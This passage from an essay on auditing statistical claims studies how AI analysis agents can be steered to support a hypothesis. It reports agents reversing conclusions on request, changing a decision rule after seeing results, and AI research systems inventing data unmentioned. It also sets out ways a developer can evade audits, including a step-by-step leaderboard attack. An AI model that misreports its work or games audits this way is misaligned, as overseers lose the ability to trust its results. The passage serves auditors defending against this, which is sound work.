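Even a complete pool would show only which results are common. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 425 statistical problems with known answers. In one cancer dataset, a few extreme cases created an apparent link between the number of mutations and the purity of the tumour sample. GPT-5.4 identified the extreme cases but still used ordinary linear regression, and reported a highly significant link. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme cases, found no significant link. If most agents made this mistake, the wrong result would have a large m-value and the right one a small m-value. Reviewers might not remove the mistake either, since GPT-5.4 also reviewed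 the analyses in the immigration pool.

Agreement among agents can come from copying. When Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of the agents that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

An unusual analysis may come from someone who knows the data better. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that in the 1996 wave of the immigration surveys, an income of 999,996 means the person gave no answer. An analyst who removed those values would be right even if everyone else treated them as real incomes.

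*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the right method from the honesty to follow it under pressure to use another. A low m-value can result from unusual ability or from dishonesty, so it is a reason to ask why the analyst chose that method, and the answer has to come from the subject matter.

### Agents told to look for support

In June 2026, a month before Miao and colleagues' study, Alizadeh and colleagues published an experiment on the same immigration question with a different result. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under neutral instructions. They then repeated the runs, adding an instruction to try other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy.

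| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of estimates significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs concluding that the hypothesis is supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little while its written conclusions almost completely reversed. An auditor who looked only at the estimates would have missed this.

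Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, compared with eight of 20 when it was told to seek support. Of the 12 support-seeking runs without a rule, at least ten concluded that the hypothesis was supported. But stating a rule didn't prevent the problem. Since 18 of the 20 support-seeking runs reached that conclusion, at least six of the eight with a rule did so, compared with none of the 11 with a rule under neutral instructions. One run introduced a new rule after seeing the results, and counted the hypothesis as supported because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the predicted direction. That agreement is weak evidence because, as with the hurricane names, estimates from the same data tend to agree.

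In a third condition, the instructions gave the agents an anti-immigration belief without telling them to look for support. Neither agent's average estimate changed noticeably, and the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose only from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex.

A third experiment helps reconcile the two studies. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets. They gave some agents a sceptical or favourable belief and told others to search for supporting results.

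| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | For and against immigration | Against immigration, and none stated | Sceptical and favourable |
| How agents chose analyses | In ten rounds, after seeing earlier results | In a written plan, before any analysis | Freely, but with a fixed quantity to estimate |
| Main results compared | The one estimate each agent reported | All estimates in each run, and the conclusion | The conclusion and its p-value |
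| Effect of belief | A gap of 2.0 points | No clear change | Modest |
| Effect of orders to seek support | Not tested | Large for Claude Code's conclusions only | Support 34 to 66 points more common than among sceptical agents |

Two differences could explain why belief affected Miao and colleagues' agents so much more. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. They also looked at the single estimate each agent picked, whereas averaging all the estimates in a run hides that choice. The agents' choice of estimate can't be the full explanation, because their average estimates had also moved apart by the tenth round.

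When the agents make their choices probably matters. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write a plan before any analysis, cover all six survey questions about welfare, and avoid tuning the results. This put them in roughly the same position as Miao and colleagues' agents in the first round, when the gap was close to zero. The studies also used different models, and nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

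Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor each agent's full record, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with neutral instructions or a stated belief, and more than half of those with orders to search. The remaining runs with orders to search still supported the hypothesis more often. Full records help an auditor, but some steered analyses look sound even to a reader who can see how the agent reached them.

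### When a model labels the data

The agents described above worked with fixed data. Many studies also use a language model to create the data, for example by labelling social media posts as hostile or not. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *LLM hacking* for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings. The term covers both honest mistakes and deliberate manipulation.

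Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than another's. They ran each test on the model's labels and on human labels for the same texts, and treated the conclusion from the human labels as correct.

| Labels from | False positive when there is no effect | Real effect missed | Real effect reversed | Overall error |
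|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall error is the average of how often the conclusion is wrong when there is no effect and how often it is wrong when there is one. Random guessing produces few false positives because it treats both groups alike. The models produce more because they can make more mistakes in one group than in the other, as with the lender that recorded defaults unevenly.

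Some of these errors are small disagreements. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the study counts that as a wrong conclusion. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred far from it. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may label more accurately. In one task, though, a model that scored 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of labelling accuracy still led to a wrong conclusion 16% of the time.

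Someone who wants a particular answer can get wrong results much more often by choosing among models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, hide 98.1% of the real effects, and reverse 68.3% of them. With only the seven best models, which a reviewer would find easier to accept, they could still produce a false positive in 69.7% of cases and hide a real effect in 68.1%.

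Using only 100 human labels, and no model labels, reduced false positives to about 10%, but a sample that small also misses many real effects. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall error was about 20%. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels reduced false positives to the intended rate, but they increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points, which in a fairness audit would leave more disparities unreported.

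### An agent asked to show that a product is fair or safe

These experiments come from social science, health research and finance, and none asked an agent to audit a product, so applying their results to fairness and safety claims is an inference. The effects could be smaller in an audit where a regulator has already fixed the measure and the data, and larger where the developer's agent can also choose the test cases or retrain the model.

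Suppose the lender from the specification curve example tells an agent, "Show that our refusals are fair to both groups." The agent could leave out withdrawn applications and report a gap of 0.4 percentage points, although other defensible analyses give gaps as high as 6.2 points. It could also report all eight results accurately and still conclude that the model is fair.

An m-value might not reveal the first of these choices. The gap of 0.4 is the smallest of the eight, so the m-value for the claim that the gap is low is 1/8, or about 0.13. That is above the 0.05 threshold for calling a result unusual, even though the agent picked the most favourable analysis available. If most agents left out withdrawn applications by habit, 0.4 would look even more typical.

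An auditor could instead give the same records to two groups of agents, one asked to defend the lender and the other to find discrimination. At $1.68 a run, 20 agents on each side would cost about $67. If the defenders report a gap of 0.4 points and the critics report 6.2, comparing their analyses should lead the auditor to the withdrawn applications. If both sides find a gap below 1 point, the instructions probably made little difference, though all the agents could have made the same mistake.

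The auditor should also not let the agent decide the final verdict. If the standard is that the 90% confidence interval must lie within 5 points of zero, a short program can check whether it does. This would stop an agent from changing the standard after seeing the results, as Claude Code did in one run. The agent could still choose which interval to submit, so the auditor has to specify the analysis as well.

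The labels behind a safety claim need the same attention. If a developer's agent can choose the judge model and its prompt, it can search for a combination that labels few responses harmful. Zhang's 12 judge prompts gave very different rates for the same responses, even though nobody had written them to make a model look safe. The auditor should have people label a random sample of the responses, including ones the judge called safe, and compare the judge's mistakes for each model or group in the claim. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a judge could score well and still miss harmful responses mainly when they come from the developer's own model.

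## Verifying a search the auditor did not see

Most corrections require either the number of attempts or the rule that chose among them, and the developer controls the record of both. Suppose a lender runs independent tests on 500 features, none of which is related to default. The best feature typically has a p-value of about 0.0014. The lender reports only that feature and nine that failed, so the auditor applies a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, and the feature passes. With a correction for all 500 tests, the threshold would be 0.0001 and the feature would fail.

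The auditor thinks that useless features get through this check at most 5% of the time. For a lender that tries 500 and reports the best, the true figure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{500} \approx 92\% .$$

Every number in the report is correct, and the nine failures make it look candid. The auditor can't infer from these ten tests that the other 490 were run, because a real predictor tested alongside nine useless features would also produce one strong result and nine failures.

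### Four safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How a developer can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration: a dated plan, filed before the analysis | Changing the feature, measure or exclusions after seeing the result | Look at the data first, or file many plans and report one |
| Complete logs of an automated search | Leaving out attempts made inside the logged system | Run part of the search somewhere else |
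| A test set held by a third party | Choosing the test cases or training on them | Submit many times and learn from the scores |
| Negative control: re-running the whole pipeline on shuffled labels | Presenting luck as a finding, even if nobody counted the attempts | Hand over a pipeline that leaves out the search |

Registries have some defences against people who file many plans. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) reports that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that OSF makes every plan public after an embargo. A company could still file through several employees or on several registries, so an auditor should ask for every plan that anyone filed about the product.

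Logs help a good deal when software did the search. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in research by two AI systems. The model classified 51% of cases correctly from the finished paper alone, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Both research systems sometimes invented data or used only part of the data they received, without mentioning this in the paper.

A complete log may be too long for anyone to read. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe one AI research run that generated about 13 million tokens (word fragments), 89% of them in work the main agent delegated to other agents. An auditor would need a language model to summarize such a log, and choosing the model and its instructions gives the auditor forking paths too. Pilditch and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original transcripts, the rule for choosing runs, the judge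 model's settings, the analysis code, the stored results and the software versions. Other people can then check the summary without rerunning the judge model, which might produce different labels.

None of this reveals a search run on a laptop that keeps no log. The auditor can compare the log with the developer's computing bill, since 500 training runs cost about 50 times as much as ten. This comparison works for large models but not for the lender's features, which cost almost nothing to test.

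### Shuffled labels

An auditor can run a negative control without an honest count of the features searched. The auditor shuffles the outcomes among the borrowers, as with the hurricane names, and re-runs everything the developer did. If the lender's pipeline searches 500 features with the threshold of 0.005, it will report at least one significant feature in about 92 of 100 shuffled datasets. The auditor then knows that finding one in the real data is weak evidence of a real relationship.

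If the lender instead hands over a script that tests only the ten disclosed features, about five of 100 shuffled datasets will produce a finding and the pipeline will look sound. The control therefore requires the code that chose those ten features. It can't cover choices a person made by looking at plots. It also won't catch leakage, such as the debt collectors' phone records, because shuffling removes the link created by leakage along with any real one.

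Luo and colleagues used a related trick to check whether AI systems had looked at the test answers. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. With 20% flipped, even a perfect rule should score only about 80% on the test set. A score of 85% on their 10,000 test cases would be too high to be luck and would suggest that the system had seen the flipped answers. Neither of the systems they checked had seen them. An auditor could plant such errors in a developer's test data, as long as the auditor keeps the only list of them.

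### What happens when a sealed test set answers many questions

A third party can keep the test answers secret and return only scores, but each score reveals a little about the answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how an ordinary analysis can go wrong this way. They generated 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new cases. Their analyst kept features that correlated with the label in both the training data and 10,000 held-out cases, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the same held-out cases.

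Someone who wants to cheat can do much better. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. In a slightly different version by Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, it works as follows:

1. Submit a random yes or no for every test case.
2. If the score is below 50%, reverse all the answers, which brings it above 50%.
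3. Repeat this many times.
4. For each case, submit the answer that most of these guesses gave.

Each guess is slightly better than chance on these particular cases, and the majority vote adds up the small advantages. With n test cases and k guesses, the final score is about

$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right) ,$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With 1,000 of each, that is 79%, and Zheng's simulation reached about 80%. On new cases the same method would be right half the time. The best single guess out of 1,000 would score only about 55%, so a correction for picking the best of 1,000 models would remove about five of the 29 points of inflation.

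Honest reuse of a test set seems to do much less damage. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared choosing among 30 random settings on a validation set with choosing among them on the test set. In almost half of the runs on one image benchmark, both methods picked the same model. On the three benchmarks in the main results, the average inflation from choosing on the test set was smaller than the normal variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of benchmark and model type. Rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image classifiers on newly collected data after years of competition on the same test sets, and found that improvements on the old tests carried over to the new ones.

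These results are less reassuring for audits than for rankings. Variation between runs can raise or lower a score, but choosing on the test set can only raise it. A regulator also usually needs to know whether an error rate is below a limit, which a stable ranking doesn't show. And the 30 settings were random, whereas a developer can study each score before its next attempt.

The third party can also leak the test questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, because their models took part in so many contests. A sealed test should run the developer's model on the third party's computers and keep the questions there.

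### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets a developer consult held-out data many times. For each model the developer asks about:

1. Calculate its average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, adjusted by some random noise, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out score with random noise added, and subtract one from a budget B.
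4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When the training score is about right, the developer learns only that. When it is wrong, the noise hides the influence of any individual case. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − β, every answer to m questions is within τ of the truth until the developer has overfitted B times. By their proof, it is enough to have

$$n = \frac{1536\, B \ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

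held-out cases. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the number of cases. The constants are enormous, though. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, answers within 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives 69 million cases. If the developer had fixed all 1,000 models in advance, about 2,100 would be enough.

Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. In their experiment with random features, they used much less noise and 10,000 held-out cases, and the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the truth. When 20 of the features did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. An auditor who copies those settings is relying on an experiment rather than the theorem.

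### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder reveals less. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the developer's previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, the published score can rise at most about 20 times however often the developer submits, so the developer learns little from the scores.

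The Ladder guarantees that the published score is close to the true score of the developer's *best* model so far. It sets no limit on the number of submissions and makes no promise about the other models. Zheng simplified the method and allowed for developers with several accounts. If a developer makes k submissions from M accounts, the chance of an error larger than the margin η is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta^2 n}{2} + \left(\frac{M}{\eta} + 1\right)\log_2 2k + 1\right) .$$

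The table gives the number of test cases that keeps this chance below 5% when the margin is 5 points.

| Submissions | Accounts | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 187,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 355,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 million |

Making a thousand times as many submissions less than doubles the requirement, but using ten accounts multiplies it by more than nine. If the developer opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder works no better than an ordinary leaderboard. The third party therefore has to know who controls each account, including any subsidiaries and contractors.

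Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far. Zheng found a way to exploit this version that a fixed margin prevents. The developer swaps one yes with one no in each new submission. If both changes are correct, the error rate falls by 2/n. Because the two submissions differ in only two places, the standard error of their difference is only about 1.4/n, so the improvement exceeds the margin and the developer learns two answers.

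An auditor often needs only a verdict, which makes the problem easier. Suppose the third party answers "pass" or "fail", allows ten attempts and stops at the first pass. Before each new attempt the developer has heard only "fail", so it could have decided in advance which model to submit after each failure. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests is therefore valid, even though the developer reacts to the answers. Dwork and colleagues use the same reasoning in a second algorithm, which counts the possible sequences of answers. Testing each attempt at a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% requires about 1.9 times as many cases for 80% power, far fewer than either leaderboard method needs.

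### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

In a clinical trial, preregistration works because the data don't exist when the researchers file their plan. A study that uses a language model to label texts has no such protection. The researcher can try prompts on the model until one gives the desired answer, register that prompt, and then "run" the study. Thomas and colleagues propose four steps to prevent this:

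1. Develop the prompt and analysis on current models.
2. Register both, along with a precise rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model, and report the result.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when presumably none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a "hack" when a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

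| | Reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Share of all usable results that were hacks | 12% | 24% |

They also followed their own procedure, registering the study on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok.

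The last row of the table helps interpret the success rates. For the food diaries, 27% of hacks worked on the next model, barely more than the 24% of all results that counted as hacks. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next, which is what a fresh test should achieve. But many of these hacks were probably luck. Someone tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that significance at the 5% level requires 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached it. For the reviews, 26% of hacks worked on the next model, about twice the overall rate, so some of those prompts had a lasting effect.

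The procedure therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A developer could also secretly register five hacked prompts. If each independently has a 27% chance of working on the next model, at least one will work about 80% of the time. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything doesn't help, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 combinations.

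The delay is short. Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about ten days. The procedure also missed no more real effects than repeating the analysis on the same model did.

In an audit, this would suit the model that judges the answers, because the model under audit is fixed. A developer could register the judge's prompt and use the next eligible judge. But a large AI company may have its own next model months before the public does and could test prompts on it, so the auditor should accept only judges from other companies.

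### What US banks have to record

US regulators' current guidance on model risk does not require banks to keep a search history, including records of discarded models, though other laws may require them to keep some records. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

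AI agents that run searches fall outside the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the guidance's statement that generative and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the agencies that issued the guidance, said in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such models. In November the OCC published a framework for its examiners, which Newsroom America describes as a resource for them and not as new expectations for banks.

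An auditor who wants to see the discarded models therefore can't rely on this guidance to preserve them. Before the search begins, she has to secure the logs by contract or through a regulator with the power to demand them.
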